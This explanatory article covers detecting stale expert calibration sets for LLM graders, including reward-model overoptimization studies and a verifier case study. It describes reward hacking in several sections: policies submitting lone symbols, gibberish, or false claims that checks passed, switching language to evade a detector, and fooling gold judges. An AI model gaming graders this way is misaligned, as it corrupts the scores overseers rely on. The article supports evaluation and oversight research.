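# Detecting when an expert-labelled calibration set has gone stale

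## What agreement on a labelled set shows, and how the set goes stale

In the automated evaluation of language models, a calibration set is a small, fixed collection of model outputs that experts have labelled. Developers use it to check or adjust the program that grades outputs in the experts' place. Most teams run this check once, before they start using the grader. They get a single figure, such as 92% agreement with the experts, and trust later grades because of it. That figure can become inaccurate even if the set doesn't change.

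A grader can take several forms. A reward model is a neural network trained to score a response to a prompt. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to give a verdict. A rubric verifier works through a list of written criteria, and an answer checker compares a final answer with a stored reference. The policy is the model whose outputs the grader scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. In reinforcement learning, the policy and the grader form a loop in which the policy produces outputs, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In other settings, the policy doesn't learn from the grades, and developers only read them, for instance to decide whether a new version is fit for release.

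Experts label few items because their time is expensive and hard to schedule. Kim (2026) describes the common routine in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. A team collects expert ratings on a convenience sample, compares them with the grader's, and relies on the grader alone once agreement passes some threshold. Teams rarely justify the sample size, which is typically a few hundred items. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated 200 cases to check an LLM judge that supplied training rewards. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used 320 human labels for validation.

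*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. If it passes 30% of all outputs, about 200 labelled examples are enough for a usable estimate of the policy's true accuracy, with an interval less than ten percentage points wide. But labels are costly, so teams collect them in advance, and the set stays fixed while new outputs keep arriving.

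### Measuring agreement

Suppose that experts and a grader each accept or reject the same 300 outputs, with this invented result:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 185 | 15 | 200 |
| Grader rejects | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict, here (185 + 85) / 300, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of expert-rejected outputs that the grader accepts, 15 of 100, or 15%. The false-negative rate is the share of expert-accepted outputs that the grader rejects, 15 of 200, or 7.5%. Many papers report the complements of these two rates, specificity (85%) and sensitivity (92.5%).

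Some agreement comes from luck. The statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out, as McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, that raters will agree some of the time even when they do not know the correct answer. His kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, experts and grader each accept two-thirds of the outputs. If they did so independently, they would both accept 4/9 of the items and both reject 1/9, so chance agreement is 5/9, or about 56%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), about 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. On the 320 labels in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the main LLM judge reached 82.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67.

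Both measures depend on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the grader. If the grader's error rates stay the same as in the example but experts accept 95% of outputs, agreement rises to 92% and kappa falls to 0.48. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a case from safety evaluation in which 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a rule. A grader that missed 43% of the violations agreed with the correct labels more often (90%) than one that missed 24% (85%), because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless outputs. Anyone who wants to know how a grader fails should therefore look separately at its error rates on good and bad outputs.

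### From the old outputs to the current ones

Agreement on a calibration set is an average over the population of outputs from which the team drew its items. If that population contains several kinds of output, with shares w₁, w₂, …, and the grader agrees with experts at rates a₁, a₂, … on each kind, the overall agreement is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … . This figure applies to today's outputs only if the grader makes errors on them at the same rate. Agreement can vary widely between kinds. Kim cites work on empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

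Suppose a policy writes solutions to technical problems. In the old set, 98% of items are ordinary and 2% use a shortcut, such as ending with a confident claim that the solution passed every check when nobody ran any. The grader agrees with experts on 93% of ordinary items and 20% of shortcut items, so overall agreement is 0.98 × 0.93 + 0.02 × 0.20, or about 91.5%. Some months later, 30% of the policy's outputs use the shortcut. Agreement on current outputs is now 0.70 × 0.93 + 0.30 × 0.20, or about 71%. Re-running the grader on the old set still gives 91.5%, because the set contains none of the new outputs.

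The weakness was present in the old set, but it was hard to see. If the set held 200 items, four used the shortcut, and about three of the grader's roughly seventeen errors were on those four. A reader going through the errors would have had little reason to single out those three.

To show what happens to the other measures, we also assume that the grader accepts every shortcut output while experts accept 20% of them, and that both accept 60% of the ordinary outputs.

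| | When the experts labelled the set | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that use the shortcut | 2% | 30% |
| True agreement | 91.5% | 71% |
| True kappa | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| False-positive rate | 12% | 51% |
| False-negative rate | 6% | 5% |
| Outputs the grader accepts | 61% | 72% |
| Outputs experts would accept | 59% | 48% |
| Agreement on the old set | 91.5% | 91.5% |

By the experts' standard, the policy has become 11 points worse, but a team that watches only the grader's acceptance rate and its agreement with the experts on the old set would conclude that the policy had improved by 11 points and that the grader was as reliable as ever. Kappa would not reveal the error, because it would also be unchanged on the old set.

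Nor does a statistical correction help if it uses the old error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend a classical formula that recovers the share of outputs experts would accept:

true acceptance = (grader's acceptance − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The formula works well when the proportion of good outputs changes, provided that the two error rates stay the same. Here the false-positive rate has quadrupled. With the old rates and the grader's current 72%, the formula gives 73%, but the true figure is 48%.

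Error rates vary this much in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the model Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions and computed Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates and equals zero for a grader that does no better than guessing. J was about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a diagnostic test from a population where the disease is common typically has lower sensitivity where the disease is rarer. An error rate applies to a particular grader on a particular population of outputs, so a team that changes either needs to check whether the old rate still holds.

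### Four causes of staleness

A calibration set is stale when a grader's agreement with its labels is no longer a good estimate of the grader's reliability on current outputs. Four changes can cause this, and they need different repairs.

As a policy improves, its outputs change. Its solutions may grow longer, its problems harder and its mistakes subtler, and a grader that reliably caught a wrong sign in a three-line calculation may miss a false step on the fourth page of a proof. A difference between the kind of items in the set and the kind now being graded is called distribution shift. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models still generalize poorly when the domain or difficulty of the questions changes, or the format of the reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to recalibrate whenever the domain, rubric, response format or model generation changes,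 because a judge that did well on concise code-review summaries may not do well on long incident reports. Teams can update the set by labelling examples of the new outputs.

Training can also favour outputs that the grader wrongly accepts. The training algorithm receives only the grade, so it reinforces a wrongly accepted output as strongly as a deserving one. If such outputs are easier to produce than real solutions, the policy will produce them more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one reason why accuracy on a static test does not guarantee that a grader will stay reliable in training. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from coverage failures, in which the grading criteria do not represent new kinds of response. Coverage failures may push scores up or down, whereas reward hacking favours errors that raise them. Fresh labels will reveal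 reward hacking but will not stop it while the policy keeps training against the same grader.

Selection can make a shortcut more common without any training or change to the policy. Suppose a developer samples 16 outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest grade, and the grader always gives a shortcut output the highest grade when there is one. A shortcut that appears in 2% of raw outputs will then appear in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of the outputs the developer keeps.

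Sometimes the grader changes because a provider replaces the model behind a hosted service, or an engineer rewords the grading prompt or moves the pass threshold. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that upgrading the judge model does not improve reliability uniformly. After a change like this, the items and their labels are still good and only the recorded agreement is out of date, so the team can run the new grader on the old set to get a valid figure, as long as the outputs have stayed the same.

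The experts' standard can also change. A company may revise its guidelines, or reviewers may start objecting to a fault they used to accept. The old labels then record a standard that nobody applies any more, and high agreement with them means the grader is matching outdated verdicts. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that calls for continued human involvement for this reason. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) adds that continuing human review catches gaps in the rubric that numerical checks of the grader against that rubric miss. The remedy is for experts to relabel the old items and probably revise the grader's instructions too.

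These changes often happen together. If a team releases a new policy and a new grading prompt in the same week, a shift in the pass rate could come from either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the grader's version and threshold with every labelled sample, so the team can later tell a change of model from a change of scoring rule.

A labelled set can be unrepresentative from the start, which is a different fault from going stale. A team may have picked easy cases or taken every item from a single model; Collot and colleagues advise including responses from several models to capture the biases specific to each. Agreement on a badly chosen set never estimated the grader's reliability on the outputs in use, so that estimate could not go stale. Medical statistics makes a similar distinction. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* distinguishes spectrum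 effects caused by flawed study designs from those that reflect true variation across populations. A year after launch, the two faults can look identical, because in both cases the grader agrees with experts less on live outputs than on the set. A team can distinguish them if experts label a sample of live outputs on launch day. If agreement on that sample is already lower than agreement on the set by more than sampling error, the set was unrepresentative. If the two figures match at launch and diverge later, the set has gone stale. Collecting newer items by the old method will fix a stale set but not an unrepresentative one.

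### The warning signals

A team can look for signs that its calibration set has gone stale by making several comparisons, which involve a few more terms. The proxy score is the score from the grader used to train the policy. The gold score, which papers also call the oracle or reference score, is the score that a more trusted source not used in training gives to the same outputs. A measurement is on-policy if it uses outputs that the current version of the policy has just produced. In a spot check, experts label a fresh sample of current outputs, and the team compares their labels with the grader's verdicts. Some teams also use the calibration set to convert raw grades into predicted expert labels. The residual is the expert's actual label minus that prediction, and residuals should average about zero while the calibration remains valid.

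| Signal | What it compares | New expert labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between proxy and gold scores | The score used in training and a more trusted score, on the same outputs | Only if experts supply the gold score |
| Changed verdicts on re-scored items | The grader's present verdicts on the old items and the experts' original labels | No |
| Disagreement in a spot check | The grader's verdicts and expert labels on a fresh on-policy sample | Yes |
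| Residuals that no longer average zero | Expert labels and the calibrated grader's predictions, on a new model's outputs | Yes, a small number |
| Distribution-shift statistics | Measurable features of the old items and of current outputs | No |

The signals that need no new labels are easy to collect, but each has limited use. Re-scoring isolates a change in the grader because, as *Who Drifted* (2026) argues, nothing else can change the scores when the items and the human labels are frozen. Distribution-shift statistics respond to any difference, including harmless ones. For example, they may flag a policy that starts to write in bullet points even if the grader handles bullet points well. An automated gold score is informative only where its source does not share the grader's mistakes. Detecting a change in the experts' own standard requires new expert labels.

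Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied every week to independent samples, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing has changed. Anytime-valid tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen bound however often someone checks the result, but they detect changes somewhat more slowly than a single test at a date fixed in advance.

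## Learned reward models compared with a gold reward, 2020 to 2022

The comparison between a proxy score and a gold score comes from research on reward models between 2020 and 2022. The policies were GPT-3-style models, weak by current standards, and the reward models learned only which of two responses a person would prefer. Later papers still use the curves from this research. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the main 2022 study as its closest empirical predecessor, and experiments with rubric graders have since shown the same pattern, in which quality rises and then falls as training continues.

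### Human preferences and the reward model's predictions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict their choices. The difference between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write high-scoring summaries, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

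To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model, the researchers varied the penalty, which produced policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimized. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. The researchers then compared how often labelers preferred the policy's summaries with how often the reward model predicted they would. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the actual rate fell below the predicted rate, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

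Anyone reading the heavily optimized summaries would have noticed the problem. One summary of a post about a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a landlord and an employee used the same odd phrases. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but the reward model had never learned to penalize this style.

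Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on pairs of summaries from a single policy:

| Source of both summaries | Reward model and labeler agree | Two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter policy before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter policy before reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 70.8% |
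| 6.7-billion-parameter policy after reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by about seven points on the trained policy's outputs, even though its training data included outputs from earlier policies trained in the same way. Agreement between labelers also fell, by about ten points, with a standard error of almost six. At least part of the reward model's drop may have come from harder comparisons, since two summaries from a well-trained policy can be close in quality. A team that sees agreement drop on current outputs should therefore have two experts label some of the same items before concluding that the grader has become less accurate.

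### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To plot quality against the amount of optimization, researchers need a measure of that amount. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = average of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the current policy favours outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If someone keeps sampling from the starting policy until an output falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence of the result from the starting policy is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. For a subset with a probability of 1%, this is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

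Best-of-n sampling, the practice of keeping only the highest-graded of n outputs, has a standard formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can level off as n grows while the formula's value keeps rising. For instance, with ten equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

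Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy further. Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies had KL divergences of 18 and 14 nats from their starting points, and the policy that produced the garbled summaries had one of 250. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, the curves below use its square root, d. The three policies were at d = 4.2, 3.7 and 15.8.

### A large reward model in place of the human

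A systematic study with human labels would have been too expensive, because differences between policies are often small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for validation.

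They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. Scores started at zero for the initial policy. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, an effect that the researchers call overoptimization. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

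Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted to each set-up. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers warn that it probably fails near that point.

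The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the logarithmic formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, had a similar error.

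### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b. The formula makes a/(2b) the distance at which the maximum occurs, though one caption in the paper labels it as the maximum score. If a/(2b) were 2, the peak would be at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs.

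For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b. Setting this to zero gives ln d = a/b − 1, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gain peaks at d = e², or about 7.4, and returns to zero at d = e³, or about 20.1. The table adds two invented columns, one for a proxy score that rises by 0.9 for each unit of d and one for the proxy's 75% agreement with the gold model on the validation set.

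| d | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 75% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 7.4 | 55 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 75% |
| 12 | 144 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 75% |
| 20.1 | 403 | 18.1 | 0 | 75% |

Validation accuracy, in the last column, can't change because the reward model and its validation pairs both stay fixed while the policy trains. It is the same at the start, when the gold score peaks, and after the gold score has lost all its gain, so only gold scores on current outputs show the decline. An unchanged grader's agreement on an old calibration set stays constant for the same reason.

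The gap between proxy and gold also opens well before the gold score peaks. At d = 3 the proxy overstates the gain by 1.0, yet further training would still raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that random error in the proxy is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. Selecting outputs with a proxy score 10 points above average then yields a gold score only 8 points above average, because noise raised some of the selected outputs' proxy scores. In this model the gold score never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to outputs moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained, which is why some later methods try to detect overoptimization by looking for distribution shift. A widening gap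 therefore shows that the proxy exaggerates progress, but training has begun to do harm only when the gold score falls.

If a team fitted the curve early in training to calculate when to stop, a small error in the fitted constants would produce a large error in the stopping point. For example, if b were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from d = 7.4 to d = 13.5, or from 55 nats to 181.

The constants also apply to only one optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither the reward model's score nor the gold score, which adds divergence without adding optimization. The measure was more consistent within one method, where a 6-billion-parameter policy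 reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy.

Penalizing KL divergence during training didn't improve the best gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a theoretical reason not to rely on such a penalty alone. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more real utility than the starting model.

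Fresh labels can move the peak. Suppose a team divides the total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on current outputs before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Using four stages raises the gain at d = 7.4 in the example from 2.2 to 5.3. Gao and colleagues derived this formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

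### Validation loss and later gold score

A fixed validation score can't show when the gold score starts to fall during a run, but it might help a team choose a reward model beforehand. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with the gold score after best-of-1,000 sampling and found "some weak evidence" for this. The relation was clear with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, where reward models did little better than chance on the validation set and optimizing against them did little to raise the gold score.

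Validation results can rule out a bad reward model, but they are a poor way to choose between several decent ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared reward models of 44 million parameters whose validation losses differed only slightly. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

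Part of the difficulty is that benchmark outputs may differ substantially from the policy's own, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead measured agreement between the proxy and gold models on the policy's current outputs every 50 training steps. With an automated gold model, this takes only computing time.

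### What changes when experts supply the gold score

Unlike human experts, a synthetic gold model can score every output at every checkpoint, and it always gives the same output the same score. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of labeler hours, and two labelers agreed on only 72% of its comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many labels. The researchers also had to check whether the labelers' standards were drifting, so in most batches they included comparisons between the same baseline policy and the reference summaries. The labelers' preference rate stayed roughly constant.

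A consistent gold source can make optimization look safer than it is. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated human annotators with language models. When the simulated annotators varied in their judgements, policies overoptimized much as they did with human labels. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with humans more often but varied little, and training on them showed no overoptimization. Consistency doesn't always hide overoptimization, since Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent and still produced a decline. But a curve from a synthetic source may misplace the point where gold reward starts to fall.

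The gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge", the best of ten samples, and 0.55 to an answer about potholes, the best of 30,000. Comparing the proxy with the gold model cannot reveal mistakes that both make. Shared mistakes also limit a check that uses human labels instead of a gold model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other for evaluation. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the held-out model's score lower. The researchers considered the test inconclusive because both models might fail in the same way.

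When experts provide the gold labels, a team sees only a few noisy points on the curve. If experts compare 200 current outputs with references and prefer the current output 60% of the time, the 95% confidence interval is about seven points either way. The team would need about 2,350 comparisons at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 62% to 58%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

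The peak is especially hard to find because the curve is flat there. In the worked example, the gold gain stays within about 2% of its maximum from d = 6 to d = 9, while the KL divergence more than doubles, from 36 to 81 nats, so stopping a little late loses almost no gold reward. By d = 15 the policy has lost about 40% of its best gain, and this drop is much more likely to be detected with a modest number of expert labels.

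## Answer graders that passed a fixed test: one failed in training, others held

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested several graders of mathematical answers twice, first on a fixed set of responses and then as the source of reward in training. Fine-tuning made one grader more accurate on the fixed set, but it failed in training. These graders decide whether a policy's final answer matches a reference answer, which looks easier than predicting which response a person would prefer, as reward models must. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and many have assumed that a policy can't easily exploit it.

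### The fixed test

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training datasets and collected two model-written responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled every response by comparing its final answer with the reference. To check GPT-4o, two human volunteers independently labelled 1,000 examples, a fifth of them from a general-science dataset outside the 8,000. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's with an average kappa of 0.93.

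The simplest graders tested were rule-based checkers, which use hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. On answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, three common checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall (also called sensitivity), the share of correct answers they accepted, ranged from 78% to 95%. For example, one checker rejected "45°" because the reference answer was written as π/4.

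A language model can recognize that the two angles are equal, but it also accepts more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid grader in which a language model checks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, recall on the DeepscaleR dataset rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. Training with the hybrid also produced a better policy. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 after training with the hybrid.

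### The fine-tuned grader in training

To improve the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On test items that the rules had rejected, the model's average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. The hybrid as a whole changed much less, because these were only the hard items left over after the rules. On DeepscaleR, the hybrid's recall went from 96.8% to 97.3% and its precision from 98.6% to 98.3%. None of these figures would have given a team reason to expect trouble.

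During training, the researchers computed a gold score at each checkpoint. They sampled 1,000 training problems, had the current policy answer them, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. For about 450 iterations the training reward and the gold score stayed close. Then the reward jumped, and the gold score later fell steeply. The same thing happened on two other datasets, one of them in general science:

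| Training data | Benchmark score before training | Rules only | Hybrid with another model | Hybrid with the fine-tuned model | Reward leaves gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | about iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | iteration 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about iteration 200 |

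The "other model" is the original 1.5-billion-parameter model in the first row and general-verifier, an openly available grading model, in the other two. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so the failure looks milder than it was. On DeepscaleR, the policy trained with the fine-tuned grader appears slightly better than the one trained on rules alone, although training with that grader later collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, recommends reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one.

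The policy had learned to stop answering the problems. Most of its exploits were either a single punctuation character or a long string of meaningless text. The rules correctly rejected these outputs, but the hybrid design sends rejected outputs to a second stage, where the fine-tuned model often accepted them. In one example, the fine-tuned model interpreted a lone opening bracket as a set containing the correct number, which was in the reference answer it had been given.

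The 8,000 test responses came from models answering the problems normally, so the test could not measure how the grader handled bare symbols or gibberish. The test's figures could still have been accurate for ordinary answers when training collapsed.

Huang and colleagues then built a separate test for such outputs. They took 471 problems and paired them with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including symbols, gibberish and bare assertions that the answer was correct:

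| Second-stage model | Precision / recall on items the rules rejected | Worthless answers accepted | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, original | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | Reward stayed close to gold score |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | Reward separated from gold score |
| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | Policy beat the one trained on rules alone |
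| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | Reward stayed close to gold score |

The grader that failed was more accurate on ordinary items than one that held and less accurate than two others, so accuracy doesn't explain the failure. It did accept worthless answers most often. But the model it was fine-tuned from also accepted 12.3% of them, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy of the same size did exploit the fine-tuned version. Each grader had only one run, so chance may have played a part.

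The fine-tuned model accepted lone symbols in 29.5% of trials. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, a symbol accepted at that rate would receive about three times as much reward on average as a real attempt. The shortcut's advantage is therefore greatest on hard problems, though training can reinforce it only if the policy produces lone symbols often enough.

The training reward could not have revealed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes the share of correct outputs as p(1 − q), where p is the share of outputs the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that exploit the grader. A training log records p but not q. In the paper's experiments, acceptance and correctness both rose when q started at 0.1. When q started at 0.5, acceptance still rose but correctness fell throughout.

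### Checking the gold source

The human volunteers labelled ordinary responses, like those in the grader's fixed test, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.93 shows little about its verdicts on the outputs of a policy that has learned to exploit a grader. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, had an average false-positive rate of 14.6% on lone symbols and generic opening phrases submitted in place of a solution.

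In the main case, the gold score fell with benchmark accuracy, so GPT-4o must have rejected many of the worthless outputs. But it may have accepted enough of the others to make the gap look too small. If 40% of a policy's outputs were worthless and GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of those, the gold score would be almost six points too high.

A gold source can also fail along with the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also misled the gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

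A small human check late in training can catch such failures. To find false acceptances, experts can label a random sample of the current outputs that the gold source has accepted. If they find no mistakes in 100, the gold source's error rate among accepted outputs is probably below 3%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A check from the start of training can't replace this one, because the model had not yet produced these outputs.

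### Correct answers that rule-based checkers reject

Rule-based checkers, by contrast, rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject more correct ones as the models they grade become stronger. Huang and colleagues found that the recall of one widely used checker averaged 92% on two models that write long chains of reasoning, well below its recall on weaker models. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways than the rules allow for. On the science dataset, where answers are less uniform, the recall of three checkers ranged from 35% to 58%.

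A calibration set built from a weak model's answers will therefore overstate the checker's recall on a stronger model's answers. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of an old policy's correct answers and 92% of a new policy's, and never accepts a wrong answer. If true accuracy rises from 50% to 53%, the measured score falls from 49.0% to 48.8%. The team would mistake a three-point gain for a slight decline. Because the proxy score is below the gold score, a team that looks only for inflated rewards will miss the error.

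Replacing the rules with a language model can introduce a new kind of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two kinds of grader on 500 answers to mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, so it graded only about half of the answers correctly.

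It is less certain that wrong rejections become more common within a single training run. Huang and colleagues compared different models, but a policy in training is rewarded for formats the checker accepts, so it can learn to use them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first. One policy then learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. Both improved at the task after a delay. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the claim that error grows during training as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer.

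Graders without a reference answer have to judge the solution itself, and a stronger policy makes them more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and grade one another's solutions. On harder problems, the graders rejected more correct solutions. When the solutions came from stronger models, the graders accepted more wrong ones, because those models' mistakes were harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader of this kind that caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% on the weak model and 83% on the strong one, though the grader was the same and neither model had been trained against it.

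### A grader that gives only a verdict

Huang and colleagues ran one more training experiment with xVerify-3B-Ia, which had accepted only 0.4% of the worthless answers. This grader is discriminative and outputs a verdict directly, whereas the fine-tuned model was generative and wrote out its reasoning first. At the seven checkpoints they report, the training reward exceeded the gold score by less than 0.004. The last checkpoint was step 550, about 100 iterations after the other run had started to fail. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, reached 21.7% at that step, as high as with any other grader they used on the same dataset.

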